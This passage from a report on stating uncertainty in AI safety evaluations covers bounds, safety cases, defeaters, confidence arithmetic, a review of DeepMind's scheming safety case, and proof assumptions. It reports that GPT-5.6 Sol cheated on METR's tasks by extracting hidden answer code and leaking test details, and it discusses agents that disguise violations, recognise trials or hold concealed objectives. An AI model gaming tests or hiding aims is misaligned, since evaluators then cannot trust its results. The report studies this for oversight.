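The same thing could happen to a safety evaluator. The judge might catch 60 per cent of violations by last year's agent but only 30 per cent of those by the new agent, which disguises them better. A reported rate of 5 per cent would then mean a true rate of 13.8 per cent, about twice what the old correction gives. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting it with an interval. The company with the coding agent has a similar problem if it tests its reviewers with planted harmful changes, which may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

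Both methods also assume the human labels are correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check model judges against human labels on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to use the results. That check finds a judge's mistakes only where the human labels are correct. If the judge and the human reviewers miss the same well-hidden violation, their agreement makes the interval narrower.

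### Runs that nobody can decide

Suppose reviewers read 100 runs and find 80 safe and 5 unsafe, but cannot decide about the other 15. What share of runs is safe?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out a way to answer without guessing. Charles Manski is an economist who has worked on this problem since the 1980s. The overall share is an average over decided and undecided runs:

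P(safe) = P(safe | decided) × P(decided) + P(safe | undecided) × P(undecided)

The reviewers' results provide every term except P(safe | undecided), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives 80 per cent and setting it to 1 gives 95 per cent. These worst-case bounds always differ by the undecided share, which is 15 points here.

Many evaluators would drop the undecided runs and report 80 out of 85, or 94 per cent. Like XCCDF's scoring, this assumes that the missing results resemble the known ones, or are "missing at random". Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here because reviewers tend to get stuck on runs where the agent did something odd. The 94 per cent figure would be right only if about 14 of the 15 undecided runs were safe.

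Collecting more runs of the same kind brings in more undecided ones. If the proportions stay the same, the ranges with sampling error included are:

| Runs | Undecided runs dropped | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% to 97% | 71% to 98% |
| 10,000 | 93.6% to 94.6% | 79.2% to 95.4% |

With 10,000 runs, the left-hand interval is only one point wide, although the evaluator knows no more about undecided runs than before. The narrow interval makes the estimate look precise even though it rests on a doubtful assumption. To narrow the right-hand range, the evaluator needs better information about the undecided runs, for instance from a specialist who can settle some of them.

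The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys in the 1950s and gave them up for that reason, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts. The same textbook notes that when researchers estimate a treatment's effect in this way, the bounds often include zero. The objection is fair if half the runs are undecided. But an evaluator can add assumptions one at a time and show what each contributes, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends:

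| Assumption about the 15 undecided runs | Share of runs that are safe |
|---|---|
| None | 80% to 95% |
| They are no safer, on average, than the decided runs | 80% to 94% |
| At least ten of them are safe | 90% to 95% |
| Both of the above | 90% to 94% |
| They are exactly as safe as the decided runs | 94% |

A reader who accepts only the assumption in the second row can then use that range and ignore the rest.

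Another way to narrow the bounds is to combine groups that should have the same true rate. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians show patient survival rates of between 40 and 70 per cent, 20 and 60 per cent, and 50 and 100 per cent. If their patients have equal chances of survival, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. A company could use this method by assigning runs to review teams at random, provided that the teams make few mistakes on the runs they decide. If the teams' ranges did not overlap, even after allowing for sampling error, at least one team would be misjudging runs.

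Bounds can also be enough for a decision. A company that needs at least 75 per cent of runs to be safe can decide to use the agent if the bounds are 80 and 95 per cent. If it needs 90 per cent, the bounds don't determine the choice, and Manski suggests choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the largest loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the company gains or loses in proportion to how far the safe share is from 90 per cent. If it uses the agent and the share is 80, it is ten points worse off than if it had waited. If it waits and the share is 95, it is only five points worse off than if it had used the agent, so it should wait. Given a report of 94 per cent instead, it would have used the agent.

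### The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the undecided cases were also the most informative ones. METR was again estimating a time horizon, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

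A run with cheating shows that the model could get the credit. It leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR published the result under three treatments of those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

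The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around the lowest estimate ends at 40 hours, so it contains neither of the others. It accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs, but not for the choice of how to count cheating. Someone who read only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" could not tell that another way of counting cheating gave 270 hours.

That choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

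METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. All of them depend on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so any estimate in the hundreds of hours is an extrapolation.

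The lowest and highest figures resemble worst-case bounds on what the model can do honestly, but they are not strict bounds, because any cheating that METR missed counts as a success under every treatment. The honest figure could therefore be below 11.3 hours even without sampling error. The middle figure corresponds to dropping the undecided runs. This made the interval extremely wide, rather than falsely narrow as in the earlier example, because the cheating was concentrated in tasks essential to the estimate.

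METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on attested evidence, and none of the three intervals measures how likely it is to be wrong.

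### Which of the ten criteria have an interval

A confidence interval needs a rate and a sample of cases from which to estimate it. For the coding agent, six of the ten criteria qualify:

| Criterion | What an interval could describe |
|---|---|
| Tests, secrets, rollback, logging | The share of future changes that would fail the check |
| Harmless changes, accurate explanations | The share of changes that are harmful or that the agent describes wrongly |
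| Permissions, approval gate | Nothing, because they concern one account's settings and one piece of code |
| Clean training | Not the criterion itself, but the gap between scores on old and new tests |
| No concealed objective | Not the criterion itself, but the share of planted objectives that a method finds |

For the four checks in the first row, the trial results are certain, and uncertainty arises only when the assessor uses them to predict future changes. The static analyser may also miss some kinds of password, so a limit on how often it raises an alarm is not a limit on how often the code contains a password.

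The two judged criteria need the most care because reviewers can miss harmful changes. If the reviewers found no harmful change among the 200 they read, the upper limit is 1.5 per cent for reviewers who catch every harmful change and 2.5 per cent for reviewers who catch 60 per cent of them. The report should give the catch rate next to the limit and explain how the company measured it.

The verdict requires every criterion, so all six limits must hold at once. If each limit is set separately at 95 per cent, the chance that all six hold could be as low as 70 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole set, the assessor can allow each limit a sixth of the 5 per cent chance of error. The rule of three then becomes roughly 4.8/*n*, and the limit from 200 clean changes rises from 1.5 to 2.4 per cent.

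Whether the developer trained the agent on the company's tests is a single fact, as is whether the agent has a concealed objective. The assessor therefore has nothing to sample, and can report only the earlier worst-case range of eight to ten criteria met out of ten. A "safe" verdict requires all ten, so the same method gives a verdict range from "not safe" to "safe", even though eight to ten sounds favourable.

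## How should a safety case state what remains in doubt?

For the two criteria that no interval can cover, the assessor can still write down what would have to be true and why someone might doubt it. Safety cases have the most developed conventions for doing this. A safety case has to show how each claim depends on the evidence, so an assessor can attach a doubt to a particular claim, item of evidence or step of reasoning.

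### A fragment of the coding agent's safety case

Part of the case for the harmless-changes criterion might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's changes to the live systems will be harmless |
| Argument | What holds for a random sample of trial changes will hold for live changes |
| Sideclaim | The live systems resemble the trial, and the agent behaves the same way in both |
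| Evidence | Reviewers' notes on 200 trial changes, in which they found no harm |

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) introduced a method for building safety cases in which a sideclaim is a condition that must hold for the argument to work. The method also separates what the evidence is from what it means. For example, "The reviewers read 200 changes and found no harm" is a measured claim that hardly anyone would dispute, while "The agent's trial changes are harmless" is the useful claim. To infer the second from the first, the assessor has to assume something about how much harm the reviewers miss.

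A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names:

| Kind of defeater | Target | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | One of the agent's changes deleted customer records | Repair the agent or narrow the claim |
| Undermining | The evidence | The reviewers read all 200 changes in one afternoon | Repeat the review with more time |
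| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The agent may have recognised the trial as a trial | Find evidence of another kind |

The last column shows why a safety case should record the kind of each doubt. Reading another 200 trial changes would address the complaint that the review was hurried, but not the possibility that the agent recognises trials.

### Confidence in Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, the search for defeaters, and residual risks. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

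Logical soundness is the main requirement. The assessor reads the argument as a proof, so the subclaims and the sideclaim must together guarantee the claim above them. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), an open defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it. A defeater that proves correct usually has the same effect. For example, if the static analyser examined an old version of the agent's code, the claim that the current code contains no password is unsupported, but it hasn't been shown to be false.

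A false subclaim also makes its parent unsupported, whereas a single failure in Kleene's table makes the whole verdict a fail. They differ because most safety arguments give reasons that are sufficient but not necessary, so a conclusion can be true even if one of them is wrong. The company's ten criteria are necessary, so if one is false, the verdict is false. The assessor has to add that rule because the general method does not include it.

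Searching for defeaters is meant to counter safety case authors' tendency to look for evidence that they are right. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters on file, since later reviewers may have the same doubts. Safety case authors must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim until they have done so.

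The writers of a safety case must consciously decide to accept a residual doubt, record that decision in the case, and show that the risk, meaning the likelihood that the doubt is justified combined with the worst consequence, is below a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts by risk. A significant doubt is above the threshold on its own, so nobody may accept it as residual. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might not be. If each static-analyser alarm that a person has dismissed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a serious fault, ten such alarms leave a chance of at most 1 per cent, which may be tolerable, while 100 leave up to 10 per cent. A negligible doubt stays below the threshold however often it occurs.

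Each residual doubt corresponds to a residual claim. For example, "the developer may have trained the agent on our tests" becomes "the developer did not train the agent on our tests". But Assurance 2.0 accepts only doubts that pose little risk, and a list of residual claims can also cover doubts that pose a great deal. Whether the coding agent has a concealed objective is a significant doubt for routine use, so the case for that use is incomplete. The same doubt might be acceptable for supervised use if the approving engineers stop nearly all harmful changes. Each entry on the list should therefore state whether someone has accepted the doubt, and for which use, or whether it still blocks the verdict.

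Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the chance that the top claim is false. The limit is the sum of three probabilities: that the argument omits a case, that some evidence does not establish its claim, and that a step of reasoning does not apply. If these are 1, 3 and 1 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent. The derivation assumes that the safety case identifies every residual doubt, which is the hardest assumption to defend.

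### Counting eliminated doubts

Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, uses defeaters to measure confidence. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. To apply the method to the coding agent, the assessor lists reasons the agent might be unsafe and tries to eliminate each one. The assessor then reports confidence as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of reasons listed and *x* the number eliminated.

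Suppose the assessor has five doubts about the reviewers' finding that the trial changes were harmless:

| Doubt | Status |
|---|---|
| Somebody picked easy changes for review | Eliminated: a program chose them at random |
| The log left out some of the agent's commands | Eliminated: the logging check passed |
| The agent altered files after the review | Eliminated: the files match the reviewed copies |
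| The reviewers missed well-hidden harm | Open |
| The agent recognised the trial | Open |

The score is 3|5, meaning that three of the five doubts have been eliminated. A program could settle only those three, and either of the other two could overturn the finding. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), the method does not define how much confidence should rise with each doubt eliminated.

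The score also depends on how the assessor divides the doubts. If the assessor replaces the doubt about the log with six doubts, one for each type of command, 3|5 becomes 8|10 without any new evidence. Searching harder for doubts can lower the score. An assessor who finds five more doubts and eliminates one of them would report 4|10, although the agent is no worse and the assessor understands it better. An assessor who missed the last two doubts in the table would have reported 3|3.

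If two teams search for doubts separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many doubts both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. Suppose one team lists 12 doubts and the other lists 10, with four on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's ten, so it may have found about 40 per cent of all the doubts. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 18 and missed about 12. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious doubts.

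A count is still useful for tracking progress on a fixed list, but a reader making a decision needs the list itself, with the open doubts at the top.

### The case for a number

A probability is the obvious alternative to a count that ignores weight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that both words and numbers can mislead. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Managers relied on quantitative risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would perform in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby consider numbers most useful for comparing arguments, finding weak points, and deciding how much evidence a less critical system needs.

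Their method works upwards from the evidence:

1. Check that the argument is logically sound and that no defeater is still open.
2. Estimate how likely each useful claim is, given the measured claim.
3. Combine the subclaims under each claim with a formula that fits how they are related.
4. Multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim.
5. Repeat until the top claim has a figure.

Take the claim that the agent's code contains no passwords or keys. Suppose the static analyser gives 95 per cent confidence, and a separate reading by the reviewers gives 90 per cent. (Bloomfield and Rushby use these figures for a different claim.) If the two methods miss things independently, multiplying the doubts (5 per cent of 10 per cent) leaves 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. This depends on the sideclaim that the methods are independent. With 90 per cent confidence in that, confidence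 in the original claim is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.6 per cent.

That is lower than the 95 per cent from the analyser alone, so an assessor who followed the steps mechanically could raise the reported confidence by discarding the reviewers' evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a second method adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But the drop comes from step 4, which gives the claim no credit when the methods are not independent. Even if the reviewers catch nothing that the analyser misses, confidence should still be the analyser's 95 per cent. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99 per cent.

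The choice of formula in step 3 matters even more. Bloomfield and Rushby apply each formula to three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
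| All must hold, and each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the concerns | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent check on the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgments can therefore produce any figure from 55 to 99.7 per cent, and a report that gives only the final figure leaves out the assumption that most affected it.

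Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two rows for general use, because confidence calculated this way falls steadily as the argument gets longer. They still use the product for chains in which every step must succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48 per cent confidence), revise the safety case within five days (81 per cent), and take the system offline within one more day (56 per cent). The product is about 22 per cent.

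### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability also hides why confidence is low. An assessor might be 50 per cent confident because there is no evidence, or because there is plenty of evidence and it points both ways. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a system called subjective logic to keep these apart. It splits confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against,

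belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

A single probability, when somebody needs one, is usually the belief plus half the uncertainty:

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 99 for, 99 against | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 198 for, none against | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 99.5% |

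An unassessed criterion belongs in the first row, and the company needs to investigate it. If a criterion is disputed, it belongs in the second row, and the company should probably stop and repair something.

The uncertainty in these formulas depends only on the number of observations. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply the formulas to a program that detects traffic cones for a driving system. It found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by hand, because the count does not reflect doubts about the quality of the test data. For a coding agent that may recognise when it is being tested, the amount added by hand would matter far more than the count.

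Herd, Kelly and colleagues also give every step of the argument its own belief and uncertainty. In their worked example, three items of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 lead to a top claim with belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim would have an uncertainty of 0.14, which comes from the reasoning. An assessor could compare the two uncertainties to decide whether to collect more evidence or repair the argument.

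The method assumes that different items of evidence come from separate sources, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Somebody also has to supply figures for every step, and few practitioners have adopted such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby object more fundamentally that these methods try to judge the logic, the counter-evidence and the strength of the argument all at once. Bloomfield and Rushby would settle the logic and counter-evidence before assigning any numbers.

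### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

That order of work is also Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence and showed that all of them can produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the main counterexamples and answer them.

In one example, a claim rests on 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods still give the parent claim high confidence. For example, averaging 19 subclaims at 95 per cent and one at 10 per cent gives about 91 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody would judge the weak subclaim to be true, so the argument would fail the logical check before anyone calculated an average.

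The reply works for a subclaim at 10 per cent but is less convincing for one at 70, which an assessor might well accept. With the other 19 subclaims at 99 per cent, the average would be 97.6 per cent. But if the parent claim needs all 20 to be true, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, so its probability is at most 70 per cent. The coding agent's verdict has this structure, so averaging is the wrong formula for it, however carefully somebody has checked the logic. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the product or the sum of doubts as a supplement, because a weak subclaim strongly affects both.

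In another counterexample, the average depends on how the argument is divided. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a natural division leaves little choice and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. A simpler answer is to have the ten new subclaims share the half of the weight that the old one had, which keeps the result at 72.5 per cent, although somebody then has to justify the weights.

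The reply is strongest on a counterexample about completeness. In one older method, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, completeness is a sideclaim and multiplies the whole result, so confidence in safety would fall from 89.9 per cent to almost nothing. (In practice they would reject the argument outright.)

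None of this makes the inputs reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the figures as subjective judgments that supplement the logical assessment. They also give a formula that puts such a figure to better use than quoting it alone:

risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

The earlier worst-case estimate for supervised use has the same form. In that estimate, about 0.1 per cent of changes are harmful and go live, and nearly all of that share comes from the 5 per cent chance that the assessor is wrong about the agent. Readers therefore learn more from being told what happens if the argument is wrong than from a more precise confidence figure.

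### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

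DeepMind's argument has two parts. A misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The reviewers praised the clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release its tests. Their difficulties began with the terms:

| Term | What the reviewers could not determine |
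|---|---|
| Severe harm | How large a harm counts |
| AI model | Whether it includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Whether it means some teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |

They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited two faulty software updates. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The 2012 update at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage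 clearly meets the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without any stealth, but because they were accidents, they do not show that a scheming model would succeed. Without a definition from DeepMind, nobody can settle whether the Knight Capital case counts against its claim.

DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that the company regarded the remaining risks as acceptable. They found no estimate of those risks and no explanation for accepting them, so they could not assess the residual risk or the overall confidence.

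They did rate how strongly the tests supported each claim, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Ability | The model did not show it reliably in these tests | The model lacks it to a degree that matters in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

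A report with one rating for each ability would have hidden the drop from the first column to the second. The reviewers used words rather than numbers because they thought the required probabilities were highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. Two of them formally weighed the evidence and found the exercise instructive but its outputs not directly useful. Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, is a proponent of quantified confidence but was content to leave the numbers out here.

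His involvement also means the reviewers judged the case partly by a standard he had helped to write. Some of their findings, such as the case's failure to follow Assurance 2.0 notation, matter less to readers who don't accept that standard. The reviewers also treated the case as support for a deployment decision, which may not have been its purpose. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind. None of this affects their complaints about undefined terms and unexplained risks.

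They advise that every defeater left in a safety-critical case should have a risk assessment that has been communicated and accepted. They suggest that reviewers judge the residual risk before reading the developer's assessment, so that it does not influence them.

### What a residual entry should contain

An entry for a residual claim needs to give the claim, who vouches for it, what follows if it is false, and what would settle it. For the coding agent, the main entries would be:

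| Residual claim | Who vouches for it | If it is false | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer did not train the agent on the company's tests | The developer, by letter | The pass on those tests means little, but the reviewers' findings stand | Comparing results on old and new tests |
| The reviewers notice most harmful changes | The company, without a measured rate | The sample of 200 supports a much weaker limit on harm | Planting harmful changes in the sample |
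| The approving engineers stop at least 98 per cent of harmful changes | The company, without a measured rate | If they stop half, up to about 2.5 per cent of all changes could be harmful and go live | Planting disguised harmful changes in the approval queue |
| The agent has no concealed objective | Nobody | The trial results and the agent's explanations are unreliable, but the proof about the approval gate stands | A blind trial with planted objectives, in part |

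The last row shows why vouching for a claim is different from accepting the doubt about it. Nobody vouches for the claim, but somebody at the company has to decide whether to go ahead without knowing if it is true. The entry should name that person or role and the use for which they accepted the doubt. If no known method would settle a claim, the entry should state that, because otherwise readers may assume nobody has tried. The same kind of entry works for the assumptions behind a proof and the developer assurances that METR lists in its reviews.

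*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer template, with 16 documentation criteria drawn from 46 papers and grouped under what, why, who, when, where and how. A card records which claim the defeater attacks, how serious it is, what triggers it, how well the mitigation works and what risk remains. It also includes a version, a date and a status such as open, mitigated or residual. These additions are useful to anyone who has to maintain a safety case after its authors have left.

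The card has no field for the person who accepts the remaining risk. Its "who" section covers the people and tools involved in the analysis, and Gohar and colleagues want the details about people limited to their professional background to protect privacy. Readers can use those details to judge whether the analysts had the right expertise, but not to establish who decided to proceed. The card also has no separate field for the evidence that would settle the question, although the sections on monitoring and mitigation come close to providing one.

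A completed form can still be unclear. One sample card concerns a drone that sometimes fails to avoid obstacles because its sensors disagree. The severity field cites delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, the frequency field gives 15 per cent of 100 missions, and the card does not explain how the two figures are related. The mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the stated rationale is poor calibration, so a reader would still have to ask whether the mitigation addresses the problem.

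An entry also needs a condition for reopening it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach a measurement with a threshold to a claim and update confidence in the claim while the system runs. Confidence rises gradually while the measurement stays within the threshold and drops at once when it crosses it. The company could reopen the entry about its approving engineers whenever it has to undo more than a set share of approved changes. The rule would not suit the entry about a concealed objective, because confidence would rise while the agent waited for an opportunity.

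With these parts, an entry takes only a few sentences:

> The residual claim is that the developer did not train the agent on the company's tests. The developer asserts this, but nobody independent has checked it. If it is false, the pass on the automated tests is weak evidence of safety, but the reviewers' findings still hold. Results on new tests would largely settle the question. The head of engineering has accepted this doubt for supervised use until the developer next updates the agent.

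### Preventing boilerplate

The usual objection to such lists is that they turn into boilerplate. A developer can attach the same twenty caveats to every model until readers skip them, and a long list can make an assessment look more thorough than it was. Gohar and colleagues share this concern, having found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors choose or omit defeaters to make a case look robust, and accept that their cards do not remove this risk.

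The hardest part of an entry to write as boilerplate is the statement of what follows if the claim is false. For example, "If the agent recognised the trial, the reviewers' 200 clean changes are not evidence about live use" is specific to one report and identifies the result that a reader should stop relying on, whereas "The evaluation may not reflect real-world performance" could appear in any report. An editor can test each entry by asking whether it would still make sense in a report on another system. If it would, the author should rewrite it or move it to an appendix.

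Length is easier to control if the entries are ordered by how much the decision depends on them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar register for the decision-maker, who records how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on that understanding. Someone who relies on a test result may not need to know how the test works internally, and can record that gap without closing it. If the decision does depend on their understanding, they must learn more, explain why they trust someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

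Omissions are harder to detect than padding, since a list of minor doubts can be specific and well written but still leave out the one that matters. The best protection is to have people who have not seen the list write their own, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend. Comparing successive versions of the list also helps. If an entry has stayed the same through three releases and nobody has tried the test that would settle it, the developer should have to explain why.

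Even a good list fails if the person who signs it has not understood it. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers to defend the safety case without automated assistance, restate part of the formal argument in their own words, and find the flaw in a plausible but faulty AI output. They have designed these tests but not yet tried them on anyone. The company could start by asking the head of engineering, before the signature, which of the eight passes would still count if the agent had recognised the trial.

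## What does a machine-checked proof leave to be stated?

The proof about the approval gate is the coding agent's sturdiest pass, because it would stand even if the agent had a concealed objective. An assessor might enter it in the report as "proved" and move on. But a proof checker establishes only that a formal statement follows from a set of assumptions:

*A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ ⊢ *S*

The proof leads from the assumptions on the left to the statement *S* in small steps, and the checker confirms that each step obeys the rules of logic. If every assumption is true, so is *S*.

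Suppose *S* is "whenever the gate releases a change, the approval database holds a record approving it". A machine-checked proof of *S* could still fail the company in three ways. *S* may not express what the company meant, since it doesn't require that a human wrote the record, so a script that approved every change would satisfy it. The proof may rely on a false assumption, such as that the database returns only records that somebody stored. Or the checker may have accepted a faulty proof.

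### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls memory and hardware for everything else. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and for some processors the proof extends to the compiled program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, in language meant for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification:

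| Subject | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and address translation correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
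| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition that the kernel must meet when it uses its own memory |
| Direct memory access | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The hardware model includes every way for information to leak |

Two further assumptions are that the underlying logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. The developers consider both very unlikely to be false and advise readers to worry about the other assumptions first.

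Several entries would be good models for a list of residual claims. The line counts show a reviewer how much code to read. Under the entry on direct memory access, anyone who adds a device with such access must verify its driver or wrap it in a verified component. The developers admit that the side-channel assumption is false and limit their conclusion to storage channels inside the kernel, excluding leaks through timing. On virtual memory, they write that "you have to trust us" to have found all the necessary conditions. The machine-checked result therefore includes an attested claim that few readers would have noticed without the list.

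The list can also get shorter. seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler on supported processors, because a separate tool verifies its output. Compared with a full residual entry, the list lacks a person who accepts each doubt for a particular use, which only the user can supply. The seL4 project also warns that the proved properties vary with the platform and configuration, and that users may expect behaviour that none of those properties covers.

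### Where verified software has failed

If the assumptions are the weak point, bugs in verified software should occur around the verified part and seldom inside it. Studies have found this fairly consistently.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gave different results when compiled with different compilers, at least one of them had a bug. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

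One of the 11 was CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the bad instructions. There were also a handful of crashes. But Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, although it found them in those of all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to part of the front end, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011.

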